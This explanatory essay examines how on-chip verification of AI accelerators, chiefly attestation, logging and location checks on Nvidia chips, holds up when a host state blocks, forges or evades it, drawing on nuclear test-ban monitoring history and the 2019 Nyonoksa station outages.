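# Whether on-chip verification keeps working after a host state stops cooperating

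## What on-chip verification is and how a host can stop cooperating

On-chip verification uses features inside AI processors to show an outside party where those processors are and what they are doing. The processors are accelerators ("chips" for short), such as Nvidia's H100 and B200, which do the vast amounts of arithmetic that modern AI requires. Developing a leading AI model takes thousands of chips or more, running for months, so governments and researchers who want enforceable rules on AI have turned to the hardware. Chips are also physical objects that few companies can make, whereas software and data are easy to copy and leave few traces. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips.

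Export controls and possible future treaties on AI both call for this evidence. The United States restricts where advanced accelerators may go, and its officials want to know whether chips licensed for one country are still there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) surveys ways to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could verify each other's compliance with a treaty. It defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules.

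Both settings involve a host and a verifier. The host is the state on whose territory the chips run, together with the operators it can direct. The verifier is the outside party that wants evidence, whether another state, a treaty body or an export-control agency. The host supplies the building, electricity and network connection, and has physical possession of the chips. A verification feature that works while the host leaves it alone may be much less useful once the host decides to interfere with it.

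### From a secret key to a signed report

The features all rely on digital signatures. A signer uses a secret key to sign a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody without the secret key can produce it. The manufacturer of an accelerator puts a secret key inside the chip, along with a small piece of code that no later update can change. Together, the key and the code are the root of trust, and every later claim about the chip is only as trustworthy as they are.

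The next component is firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip and controls its functions. The vendor signs each version it approves. Under secure boot, the fixed code checks that signature at every start and loads only firmware that passes. This check matters for verification because firmware constrains everything the chip does afterwards, including whether it keeps an accurate log. The vendor normally controls firmware approval, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says it may be feasible to give that control to a verifier who distrusts the vendor.

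A verifier who receives a signed report can then make three inferences. If the signature is valid, the report came from a holder of the key. If the key has never left the chip, the report came from the chip. If the chip runs only approved firmware, the report is true. Mathematics secures only the first inference, while the other two rest on assumptions about a physical chip on someone else's premises.

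On this foundation engineers have built, or proposed, four families of features.

The basic form of on-chip verification is attestation, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as signed evidence from hardware about its identity, configuration and operating state. Nvidia's recent accelerators already produce signed attestation reports, which cover the state of the firmware but, as *5G CATS* (2026) points out, not the chip's physical location. Confidential computing builds on attestation. It protects a workload from the machine's operator and lets an outsider check, through the signed report, that the protection is active.

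Usage logging records the work a chip has done. The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) considers them the weakest basis for policing an adversary, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and because firmware can access them. More ambitious schemes would have the chip store cryptographic commitments, which are short fingerprints that match only the original data without revealing it. An inspector could later check a declared training run against these commitments.

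A chip's location can be checked with a landmark server, a trusted machine at a known place. The server sends the chip a challenge and times the signed answer. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer shows that the chip is within a certain distance of the server. A slow answer proves little about where the chip is, since congestion or an indirect route can delay any message.

Expiring licences go beyond reporting by making the chip slow down or stop unless it receives a new signed permission from time to time.

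### Four ways to stop cooperating

The easiest way for a host to stop cooperating is to block check-ins, the network exchanges in which a chip answers a verifier's challenge. An operator needs no laboratory for this, only control of the chip's network connection. In the scheme that Avellar and Grunewald describe, the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the export controls, would ask exporters or end users to start the exchange themselves, so a host can block it by doing nothing. Check-ins can also be missed for innocent reasons. A chip in a crate or a warehouse cannot answer a challenge, so the method cannot check chips between export and installation.

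A more determined host can open the hardware, usually to look for the secret key. Scher and Thiergart regard protecting that key as the main security problem for location reports, because anyone who extracts it can fake the chip's position by having another device in the permitted place answer as if it were the chip. Present chips are poorly equipped to prevent this. According to a report by the research institute RAND, cited by Ansari, the H100's security features serve cloud companies whose customers share machines, and do not protect the chip's operation against physical attack.

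Altering the firmware can be even more useful to the host, since an undamaged chip may then sign false reports with its genuine key. To do this, the host needs a flaw in secure boot, a stolen signing key or a compliant vendor. Flaws are not rare. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module in 2020, and they cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. They also concede that some security records have improved, and that Apple's phones are much harder to unlock than a decade ago. However, a vendor can patch some firmware but usually cannot patch silicon. They calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

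Finally, the host can leave the electronics alone and move or substitute the chips. US prosecutors have accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of doing this. Fortune (2026) reported that the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers after the real ones had gone to China, and that a surveillance camera recorded someone using a hair dryer to transfer serial-number stickers. The dummies allegedly passed an inspection and later an audit by the US Department of Commerce. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant is said to have posed as an assistant from a local law firm while the inspectors were there.

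Attestation would have helped in that warehouse, because a replica with a real chip's sticker cannot sign anything. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors use serial numbers only as a first screen and then demand a signed report from a chip that is switched on. But this works only if the keys are still inside the missing chips. A host that can extract keys as well as move hardware could supply the replicas with signatures.

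### Missing evidence, forged evidence and the open break

If a host blocks check-ins, the verifier doesn't receive the reports it is due. This leaves it uncertain, but it knows that evidence is missing and can act on that. If the host extracts keys or alters firmware, it can forge reports that have valid signatures but false content. A verifier that trusts these reports will be confident and wrong, which is worse than having no mechanism if the verifier has cut back on inspections because the reports looked good.

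A host can falsify a log by withholding records if the verifier assumes the log is complete. If a chip runs eleven jobs and the operator deletes the entry for one, the remaining entries are genuine but the log falsely shows only ten jobs. Baker and colleagues therefore look for a form of secure boot that would prevent a host from deleting a record or avoiding its creation.

What a verifier can conclude from a host's silence depends on rules the parties agree on beforehand. In nuclear non-proliferation, Baker and colleagues observe, inspectors may presume that an uncooperative party is hiding a substantive violation, and a treaty can also make the refusal itself a violation. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further by requiring operators to power off any chips about which its technical body cannot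 get sufficient assurance. On-site inspectors or another approved method must then keep confirming that the chips stay off. A host therefore gains nothing by withholding evidence, but the rule works only if the host obeys it or inspectors are still on site.

A host's breach can be covert, meaning it cheats while appearing to cooperate, or open, meaning it stops cooperating without hiding it. Forgery belongs to covert breaches, since a false report has little purpose once the host has stopped pretending. Missing evidence occurs in both. For example, the breach is covert if an operator falsely blames a week of silence on a damaged cable, and open if a government switches off every check-in and announces it.

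### The cheat who must not be caught

A host that secretly stops cooperating fits the cryptographic model of a covert adversary, which is willing to break any rule but wants to avoid being caught. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) proposed this model for protocols in which several parties who do not trust one another compute a joint result from private inputs. Earlier work had assumed either that all parties followed the protocol but tried to learn extra information, which was too generous, or that a cheating party would do anything at all, which made the protocols very inefficient. Aumann and Lindell thought their intermediate model fit many business, political and diplomatic settings.

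Their definition uses a number ε between 0 and 1, called the deterrence factor. If a party follows a strategy that would succeed in cheating with probability *p*, the honest parties must catch it with probability at least ε × *p*. The requirement is multiplied by *p* because someone who cheats in one run out of a hundred can't be caught more often than that. The protocol must also accuse only real cheats. Otherwise, they note, a guilty party could always blame a malfunction.

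Aumann and Lindell leave the weighing of risk against benefit informal, but it is easy to write down. Let *G* be the expected gain from cheating and *C* the cost of getting caught. Cheating does not pay when

ε × *C* > *G*.

That version assumes the cheat keeps the gain even after detection. In the strictest of the three definitions, a detected cheat learns nothing, and the condition relaxes to ε × *C* > (1 − ε) × *G*. With ε at one half, the penalty must exceed twice the gain if a detected cheat keeps it, but only the gain itself if a detected cheat learns nothing. Similarly, in AI, a verifier who detects a forbidden training run halfway through may prevent the host from ever having the model, while one who finds out a year later is too late to do so because the host already has it.

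Repeated checks also make a breach harder to hide. If each check has a 10 percent chance of exposing a breach and the checks are independent, twenty checks have about an 88 percent chance of exposing it. But independence is an optimistic assumption, because a host can rehearse on its own copies of the hardware, and a forgery that passes one check will probably pass the rest for the same reason.

The model stops being useful once a host breaches openly, because detection is certain and better sensors or more frequent checks change nothing. The host's decision then depends on whether it gains more than it loses by leaving. The theory treats quitting separately, and in its two stronger definitions a party may abort, after which the others learn who quit but may never receive the result. A verifier facing an open breach is in much the same position, so deterrence has to come from something other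 than detection. Baker and colleagues list possible responses that include sanctions, export controls, withdrawal of security guarantees, military attack, and other parties ceasing to comply too.

A host could also claim a breakdown, which falls between hiding and quitting. In the conference version of their paper, Aumann and Lindell acknowledge that an honest party's computer may crash and that treating every halt as cheating could be unfair. They reply that an honest party can save its state to disk and resume, so a crash that also destroyed the disk at the critical moment would look highly suspicious. A data centre could similarly be required to keep signed logs through any outage and hand them over when the connection returns. A host with a genuine fault could do this easily, but one that had used the outage to run forbidden work would have to forge the logs.

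### Who is attacking, and how strong the hardware has to be

Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers, objecting that much of the debate treats a chip as either tamper-proof or not. Commercial actors want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties, and mostly exploit weak firmware protection and faulty licence checks. Signed firmware with properly enforced secure boot can in principle stop them. Well-resourced non-state groups in permissive jurisdictions can physically attack selected chips, using commercially available equipment to extract secrets or corrupt a licence check. Nation-states have laboratories that can read out or rewire the circuits of an individual chip.

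A host state belongs in the top tier of attackers and has unlimited time alone with the chips. But Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a very capable state to attack thousands of accelerators one by one. The greater danger is a backdoor inserted during design, fabrication or packaging, which would spread across a whole production run. The argument about attacking chips one by one seems sound if every chip has its own secret, but it would fail if opening a single chip revealed a flaw that software could exploit on all the others.

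Ansari concludes from these tiers that hardware should make evasion more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups, and should ensure that a state that attacks its own chips leaves traces inspectors can later find. This standard requires tamper evidence rather than tamper-proofing, so the hardware need not withstand every attack. Its model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitor nuclear material in much the same way. The case is persuasive for covert breaches, because a host that fears exposure has reason to fear leaving traces. But inspectors have to examine the chips to find those traces. Baker and colleagues say that secure boot needs random inspections unless it is tamper-proof. Ansari acknowledges that the IAEA works by the consent of its member states and cannot shut down a nuclear plant remotely. If a host expels the inspectors,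 they cannot check the chips for tampering, and the verifier knows only that they were expelled.

Ansari rates twenty mechanisms on a scale from deployable now to speculative, and finds that those which treaties need most are also the least mature. Research is still needed on several core parts of a treaty system, which include on-chip metering of computation, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, tamper-reacting enclosures and hardware off-switches. The core would also include physical inspection and controls on the chip supply chain, which are wholly or partly available today but are not features of the chip. Ansari repeats an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be present in enough chips. The ratings are one author's reading of the published literature, and secret work may be further along, but Baker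 and colleagues similarly judge that on-chip methods will probably remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress.

### With the host's help or without it

Cooperative verification produces evidence only if the host allows it, by keeping the devices powered and connected or by admitting inspectors. Remote monitoring, such as by satellite or distant seismometer, gathers evidence without the host's help or consent. Whether on-chip features count as cooperative verification or remote monitoring is a matter of political dispute as well as engineering.

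Koopmanschap and Barten separate the task of keeping known chips within the rules from that of finding hidden ones, and they judge that the search for hidden chips fails first as facilities shrink. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Finding a data centre by satellite also does not reveal what its chips are computing. Intelligence agencies can sometimes learn more, and Baker and colleagues count their work as a layer of verification that a state may be able to run on its own, though with uncertain results. Scher and Thiergart conclude that verifying an AI agreement will require some participation from the countries being monitored.

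The answers to four questions show how far a mechanism depends on the host's participation. Which parts of it stop working when the host stops cooperating? What can the host forge, and on how many chips? What can the verifier still conclude, either from evidence it already holds or from the host's withdrawal itself? What consequences does the host face for withdrawing, such as disabled chips, lost supplies or the presumption that it has something to hide?

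## Test-ban monitoring stations on the host's own soil

Arms controllers faced the same questions about nuclear tests decades before they arose for chips. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and in 1974 to keep underground tests at or below 150 kilotons. Underground explosions send seismic waves through the Earth, as earthquakes do, so each side could monitor the other with seismometers. The best place for a seismometer to detect small explosions was inside the other country, where that country's government had physical access to it.

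### What a station inside the country adds

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for the US Congress, cites a quarter-kiloton Soviet explosion that instruments in Norway recorded from 3,800 kilometres away. A network entirely outside the Soviet Union could already detect explosions below one kiloton anywhere in the country, and could distinguish explosions of about one kiloton or more from earthquakes, provided nobody tried to hide the explosions.

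A tester could conceal an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which might weaken the signal by a factor of 70 at low frequencies but only by a factor of 7 to 10 at high ones. The high frequencies would therefore carry the best evidence, but those from small explosions do not always reach stations abroad. The Office of Technology Assessment considered outside stations sufficient above 10 kilotons, because no method of evasion was credible at that size. Between 10 kilotons and 1 or 2, a verifier would need treaty rules on large industrial explosions and stations throughout the Soviet Union, which would be more useful for identifying events than for detecting them. Most experts thought that this combination could verify compliance with a limit of around 5 kilotons. Below 1 or 2 kilotons, even a dense internal network might detect an explosion without being able to establish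 that it was nuclear.

### A seismometer the host can read but not forge

Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear-weapons laboratory in New Mexico, spent decades building stations that could run unattended. *Sandia's FACT Site*, the laboratory's history of its test ground, describes an early Unmanned Seismic Observatory that could detect tampering. The National Seismic Station followed in 1978, once satellites could carry its data. In 1981 and 1982, Sandia set up a regional network to test the equipment over long periods.

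Gustavus Simmons of Sandia devised the cryptography for such stations, and Omura (1990) describes the design in *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications*. A tamper-proof module inside the seismometer signs each block of seismic data with a secret key that the host does not know. The readable data and the signature go to both governments, and perhaps to the United Nations. Either government can check the signature, but the host cannot produce a valid one for data it has made up.

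All of this fails if the host can dig up the package and extract the key. One defence is to have the package erase the key when it senses an intrusion, which engineers have since proposed for chips.

The host is allowed to read the data because it might otherwise suspect the foreign instrument of sending out intelligence along with the seismic readings. The verifier needs proof that the readings are genuine but does not need them to be secret. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, calls this "authentication without secrecy" and explains why it was hard to achieve with older cryptography, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts.

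Suppose a reading is 48 bits long. The station adds 16 zeros and encrypts all 64 bits together, so that changing any part scrambles the whole block. The verifier decrypts the block and accepts the reading if the zeros are there. Only 2⁴⁸ of the 2⁶⁴ possible blocks pass this test, so a forger guessing at random succeeds once in 2¹⁶, or 65,536, attempts. But the host needs the key to read the block, and could also use it to encrypt false readings. The compromise was to give the host each key just after the station had used it, so that the host could check the readings, but only after they had left the country and it was too late to stop them.

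Public-key cryptography removed the conflict by separating the ability to read messages from the ability to create them. The host can have the decryption key from the beginning and read every message before forwarding it, but it cannot encrypt a false one. The drawback for the verifier is that the host can also refuse to forward a message after reading it. Later designs also let the host review the data before the monitor receives them. Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014) describe a warhead-monitoring device, the Red Box, which signs the data and sends them to the host, which reviews them and passes them to the monitor.

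The verifier also had to convince third parties. If it knew the station's secret key, the host could accuse it of fabricating the evidence. Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, solved this by chaining two or more authentication channels, so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. Nobody can then forge data undetectably unless all the parties collude. Simmons called this a complete technical solution, but he assumed that a working data system existed and that deception was possible only by manipulating its data, so his solution does not cover a host that cuts the cable.

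### Messages hidden inside a signature

Simmons also found that a message could carry hidden information even if the host could decrypt all of it. Suppose the station has two secret encryption keys instead of one, and the host's decryption key turns the output of either into the same correct reading. The host decrypts the message and finds nothing wrong, but a receiver who knows both secret keys can work out which one the station used, and so learns one extra bit. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

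Digital signatures can hide far more than one bit. In the scheme that Taher ElGamal had recently proposed, the signer has a secret key *u* and picks a new random number *r* for each message *m*. The signature is a pair of numbers. The first, *x*, comes from raising a public number to the power *r*, modulo a large prime *p*. The second, *y*, solves

*m* = *ux* + *ry* (mod *p* − 1).

The signer can replace the random *r* with a secret message. Anyone who knows *u* can then recover the message by solving the equation for *r*, while the host sees a valid signature on an ordinary reading. Simmons calculated that the hidden channel could carry as much information as the open one, and that detecting it would be as hard as breaking the signature scheme itself.

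According to Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, the discovery of subliminal channels arose from a plan the United States was considering in 1978 to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Ten hidden bits can identify one silo in 1,000, so a small leak could have defeated the purpose. *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), a post on a cryptography blog, reports that the US National Security Agency thought such a leak would work in theory but be easy to prevent in practice, and that one reader doubted Simmons's account of the background.

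The same suspicion could arise over chips. A state that lets foreign-made accelerators send signed reports abroad may be able to read every field in those reports and still be unsure whether the signatures contain hidden information.

### Five stations stop transmitting

The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. The treaty's monitoring network has more than 300 facilities, about 80 of which are radionuclide stations that sample the air and identify radioactive isotopes by their gamma rays. Sandia worked on signatures for this network too. Draelos, in *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended authenticating data at all critical stations, and *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* found the technology ready for radionuclide stations. However, each country operates the stations on its own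 territory, and in Russia the Defence Ministry runs them.

On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a Russian military test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed seven people. Webb (2019), in *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*, reports that analysts at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies concluded from satellite images and ship-tracking data that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. By 13 August, only two of Russia's seven radionuclide stations in the test-ban monitoring network were still sending data.

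DW's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* names the five stations that stopped sending data. The CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna, released a simulation of the radioactive cloud, which the University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)* summarises. The table compares the dates the stations stopped with that simulation.

| Station | Data stopped | Cloud due, by simulation | On 20 August |
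|---|---|---|---|
| Dubna | 10 August | 10 August | Silent |
| Kirov | 10 August | 11 August | Silent |
| Zalesovo | 13 August | 13 August | Silent |
| Bilibino | 13 August | Possibly 15 to 18 August | Sending again |
| Peleduy | By 13 August | No date given | Sending again |

Russian officials first told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". But on 20 August the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that handing over the data was "entirely voluntary for any country" and that the accident was no business of the CTBTO, according to VOA's *Russia to Nuclear Test Ban Monitor* (2019). He had a legal point, because the treaty had not entered into force. Eight states, including the United States and China, had not ratified it. *Russia says it doesn't have to share data on nuclear blast* (Finnegan, 2019) quotes a CTBTO spokesperson who agreed that sharing data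 was "not binding". When two stations came back and began filling in the missing data, the organisation's head publicly praised the Russian operators for their cooperation.

Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, a scientist at the Middlebury Institute, calculated that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to fail independently within days of one another (Pollack, *Guest Post*, 2019). This rules out five separate breakdowns but not one fault in a shared network, which is closer to what Russian officials had claimed. Such a fault would have had to strike Dubna, Kirov and Zalesovo just as the cloud was due, yet spare the stations in Ussuriysk and Kamchatka, which Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) places away from the cloud's path. A deliberate shutdown is the better explanation, though nobody outside Russia has proved it.

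The motive was probably to keep the missile's design secret. Officials had described the device as an "isotopic power source", which suggests a battery powered by radioactive decay, but US officials believed it was a reactor. Meduza points out that isotope measurements could probably have settled the dispute and might have revealed how the engine was built.

### What the stations abroad could still show

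The shutdown did not hide the explosion. NORSAR, the Norwegian institute that runs seismic and infrasound stations, reported in *New data sheds further light on description of incidents reported in North-Russia* that sensors at Bardufoss in northern Norway recorded the blast at 06:00 UTC as a pressure wave in the air. Seismic instruments also recorded it, so the explosion must have been in contact with the ground or water. The CTBTO confirmed that one seismic and three infrasound stations had recorded the explosion.

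Stations abroad were much less useful for identifying what had exploded. NORSAR's radionuclide station on Spitsbergen was upwind and could not have sampled the cloud, and the downwind stations had stopped sending data, so the treaty network had no relevant radioactivity record. Norway's nuclear safety authority found tiny amounts of radioactive iodine near the Russian border but could not say whether they came from the accident, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian rocket accident likely had 2 explosions, Norway monitor says* (2019). The second explosion in that headline was also uncertain, because NORSAR acknowledged that the signal might have come from mining in Finland.

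The best isotope evidence came from Russia's national weather service, Roshydromet, which published a list of isotopes detected in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. Pollack notes that the isotopes confirm nuclear fission but reveal little else about the device. One Russian agency had thus disclosed part of what another had apparently tried to conceal, and a verifier cannot count on that happening again.

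Two years earlier, in September and October 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* describes how atmospheric modelling traced it to the southern Urals, which contain the Mayak nuclear complex, although Russian authorities repeatedly denied any involvement. In that case the wind had carried the evidence across the border, so Russia could not withhold it.

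### How much to read into a silence

Signatures would have made no difference in August 2019, because they let a verifier reject forged data but cannot make a host send data. They also do not prove that the sensor measured the right thing. If a host fed filtered air into a radionuclide station, the station would still sign the measurement, which would be authentic but useless to the verifier.

How strongly a station's silence suggests concealment depends on how often stations fail for ordinary reasons. Let *s* be the probability that a station goes silent in a given week if the host is hiding something, and *f* the probability if it is not. A silent week multiplies the odds of concealment by *s*/*f*. Suppose *s* is 80 percent and the verifier starts with odds of 1 to 100. A silent week then raises the probability of concealment to about 29 percent if *f* is 2 percent, but only to about 4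 percent if *f* is 20 percent.

A verifier's initial suspicion of an outage depends on what other sensors have detected. The stations' outages in August 2019 were so suspicious because infrasound sensors had already detected an explosion upwind of them. Without that record, the same outages might have looked like poor maintenance.

Even a very suspicious silence doesn't prove a violation. NORSAR noted that the accident was outside the scope of the test-ban treaty, so Russia was probably hiding a weapon design rather than a forbidden test. A host that blocks check-ins from its chips might likewise be training a prohibited model or protecting a military project that the agreement allows. The verifier would need other evidence to tell which, unless the agreement made the silence itself a breach. The test-ban network had no such rule in force, and the main consequence for Russia was suspicion.

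### Whether chips have stations abroad

A nuclear explosion sends waves through rock and air whether or not the host consents, and it often releases particles that drift across borders. Computation produces no comparable signal. Satellites can locate a large data centre but can't show what its chips are computing. Similarly, sensors abroad established when and where the 2019 explosion happened, but not what had exploded.

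Landmark servers can be in another country, like test-ban stations abroad, but they measure nothing unless the chip replies over a connection that the host controls. If the replies stop, intelligence work and records of chip sales can provide only some of the missing information.

Unlike a seismometer, which is of no use for building bombs, an accelerator can still train models after it stops reporting to the verifier. A host that ends monitoring therefore keeps all of its computing power, unless the chips need the verifier's continued permission to run.

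## Attestation on Nvidia accelerators when the host holds the hardware

Nvidia designed its accelerators' attestation feature for cloud customers. A bank or hospital that rents accelerators in someone else's data centre can check the machine's signed reports before sending any data. A verifier would use the same reports to learn what a foreign state does with chips in its own buildings.

Nvidia added the necessary parts over several generations. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the V100 authenticated its firmware, the T4 also encrypted it to make it harder for attackers to search for flaws, and the Ampere generation added a separate microcontroller to check it. The Hopper-generation H100 was the first to support confidential computing. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* now lists Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips, up to whole racks of them.

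Outsiders cannot fully inspect the design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) had to reconstruct it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* from white papers, patents, open-source drivers and experiments on an H100. When they scanned the chip's control registers from the host's side in confidential mode, 1,042 fields still returned data, and they called on Nvidia to explain what these fields do. A state that relied on this design to monitor a rival would be trusting parts that only Nvidia understands.

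### From a fused key to a signed report

Nvidia burns a unique device identity key into fuses in each chip at the factory. Nobody can change the key later, and only one security processor inside the chip can read it.

When an H100 boots, secure boot starts its control processors one after another, and each piece of firmware checks the next until the whole control system is running. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) write in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the chip "will always run only authenticated and uncorrupted firmware".

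The chip also measures its firmware by computing a hash of each component. It derives another key, the attestation key, from the fused secret and some of these hashes, so changing the firmware they cover changes the key. The chip then uses its device identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.

To request a report, a verifier sends a random number, which the chip includes in the report so that the host cannot reuse an old one. The report also contains 64 measurement records and the firmware and driver versions, and the chip signs it with the attestation key.

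Gu and colleagues describe how the verifier checks the attestation report. Five certificates link the attestation key to the device identity key and then to Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier keeps its own copy of the root certificate because a corrupted driver might supply a false one. It checks with an online Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the others. It then downloads signed files of reference values (the measurements that approved firmware should produce) and compares them with the report. A mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.

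Nvidia's accelerators can do confidential computing only in a server whose main processor, or CPU, has a matching feature, which Intel calls TDX and AMD calls SEV. The CPU runs the customer's software in a confidential virtual machine, an isolated part of the server whose memory the CPU encrypts to keep the operator from reading it. Software inside this virtual machine checks the accelerator's report and sets up encrypted communication with the accelerator. According to Intel's documentation, the accelerator's trust model "relies on" the CPU.

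A remote verifier needs two reports. The accelerator's report shows that a genuine Nvidia chip is running approved firmware, and the CPU's report shows which software controls the chip.

### What a valid report leaves open

If every check succeeds, the verifier knows that a particular Nvidia chip, running approved firmware, answered this challenge. It doesn't know where the chip is. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) notes the same gap in CPU reports, which certify what code is running but not where. Nvidia collects the IP addresses of machines that use its attestation service, but an operator can relay that traffic through another country.

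The accelerator's report also doesn't show what the chip is computing, because its measurements cover firmware and settings, not the AI model in memory. But the CPU's report includes measurements of the software in the virtual machine, so a verifier could recognise a program it had approved. However, developers can use the same software to train a permitted model or a forbidden one. The measurement would prove compliance only if the approved program enforced the rule itself, for example by stopping after a set amount of computation.

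An attestation report also describes the chip at only one moment. Changes to the confidential mode setting take effect when the chip restarts, so a chip could pass a check in the morning and run outside the mode in the afternoon. This matters little to commercial customers, because their own software checks the accelerator before sending it any data. That safeguard works because the customer and the operator have different interests. In a government's own AI programme they are on the same side, and neither has any reason to withhold data from a chip running outside confidential mode.

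Attestation also provides no information about chips that never report. Suppose a vendor has shipped 10,000 accelerators to a country and 9,400 report. The other 600 may be broken, in storage or running in an undeclared data centre, and the verifier knows they exist only because it has the sales records.

A host can also disconnect the chips, since confidential computing, as Gu and colleagues note, does not guarantee availability. Blocking Nvidia's services entirely would do the host some harm, because its own cloud customers need them too. Intel says that even its option for checking Nvidia reports locally depends on Nvidia for reference values and revocation data. A country that sells cloud services to foreign banks would therefore lose something by blocking Nvidia, but a military laboratory probably would not.

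### A design for a guarded building

Gu and colleagues write that Nvidia's design covers an attacker who may control all of the server's ordinary software, intercept traffic between the CPU and the accelerator, try to replace the firmware, and unplug the accelerator. The design excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside. They say modern packaging makes this difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That is a good deterrent for a thief with one accelerator, but a state with tens of thousands can ruin a few dozen while learning how to probe them.

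Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how Nvidia uses encryption to protect the link between CPU and accelerator against physical attacks. They treat restricted entry, vetted technicians and isolated management networks as familiar data-centre security, to which trustworthy hardware adds another layer. But when the host is the suspect, it chooses the technicians and decides who may enter.

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Purdue University reported in *TEE.fail* that they had extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers with trusted status. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had put a comparable set-up at around $170,000. With a stolen key, they could sign reports of their choosing for software that had no protection. They also extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 server processors.

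Nvidia's attestation failed as a result. The researchers passed the check by presenting a genuine report from an accelerator in a different computer as if it came from their own, while running workloads outside any protection. Forging a CPU report let them do this without the accelerator's own key, because the check relied on the CPU to establish which accelerator the software was using.

Both CPU makers responded that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives it as the reason for planning no mitigation. The position is defensible in a commercial cloud, where the operator guards the building and the chip protects customers from the operator's software. It leaves a gap in arms control, because nobody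 the verifier trusts is guarding the building.

If 1,000 different accelerators answer fresh challenges, the verifier can still conclude that 1,000 genuine accelerators exist and are switched on, because TEE.fail did not expose their device keys. But it can no longer be sure which computers they are in or what software controls them. A treaty could therefore still use the reports to count chips, but a scheme that relied on approved monitoring software would be open to forgery.

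The attack also weakens Ansari's argument that a state could not economically attack thousands of accelerators one by one, since the host can attack the CPUs instead. Gu and colleagues' test server had eight H100s, and at that ratio 100,000 accelerators would need 12,500 servers. A single stolen key could sign reports for all of them, but a verifier with a list of processors would notice the same processor identity in every report. To avoid this, the host could take a key from every server. If each server took a technician one day, fifty technicians would finish in 250 working days. A state could afford that, but it would also have to keep all fifty from disclosing the work.

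### Firmware that the host would rather not update

Secure boot prevents a host from loading firmware that it wrote itself. It may not prevent the host from loading an old Nvidia version with a known flaw, because that version still has a genuine signature. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a minimum version number in the chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes the number as a ratchet that can move up but never down. When someone finds a flaw, the vendor should release corrected firmware and instruct owners to install it and raise the minimum.

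*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concludes that voluntary updates are insufficient where a system has to guarantee compliance with new rules, because operators can choose not to install them. A vendor can advance the ratchet in the factory on chips it has yet to sell, but it needs the host's help to do so on chips already in a foreign data centre.

Attestation at least shows when an uncompromised chip is running old firmware, because the report includes the version. Nvidia can also revoke the reference values for a flawed version. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* says that a revoked driver or firmware version is "no longer usable" and that users must switch. In practice, the chip fails its attestation check but can still compute. A verifier can then demand an update and treat refusal as a breach.

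This works only if the host cannot use the old firmware to obtain something that lets it forge new reports. Scher and Thiergart write that the H100 appears to have rollback protection, but that the current implementation is probably not secure enough and that verification might need new chips. They are judging it against a well-resourced state, a much harder test than Nvidia's commercial customers require. They are also unsure whether existing chips could withstand physical attempts to extract a key. Their ratings are preliminary, but experience with CPUs supports their caution. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026), Shen and Qin reported using software alone to extract the root secret of the EPYC Milan, an older AMD server processor, which let them forge valid reports for any firmware version.

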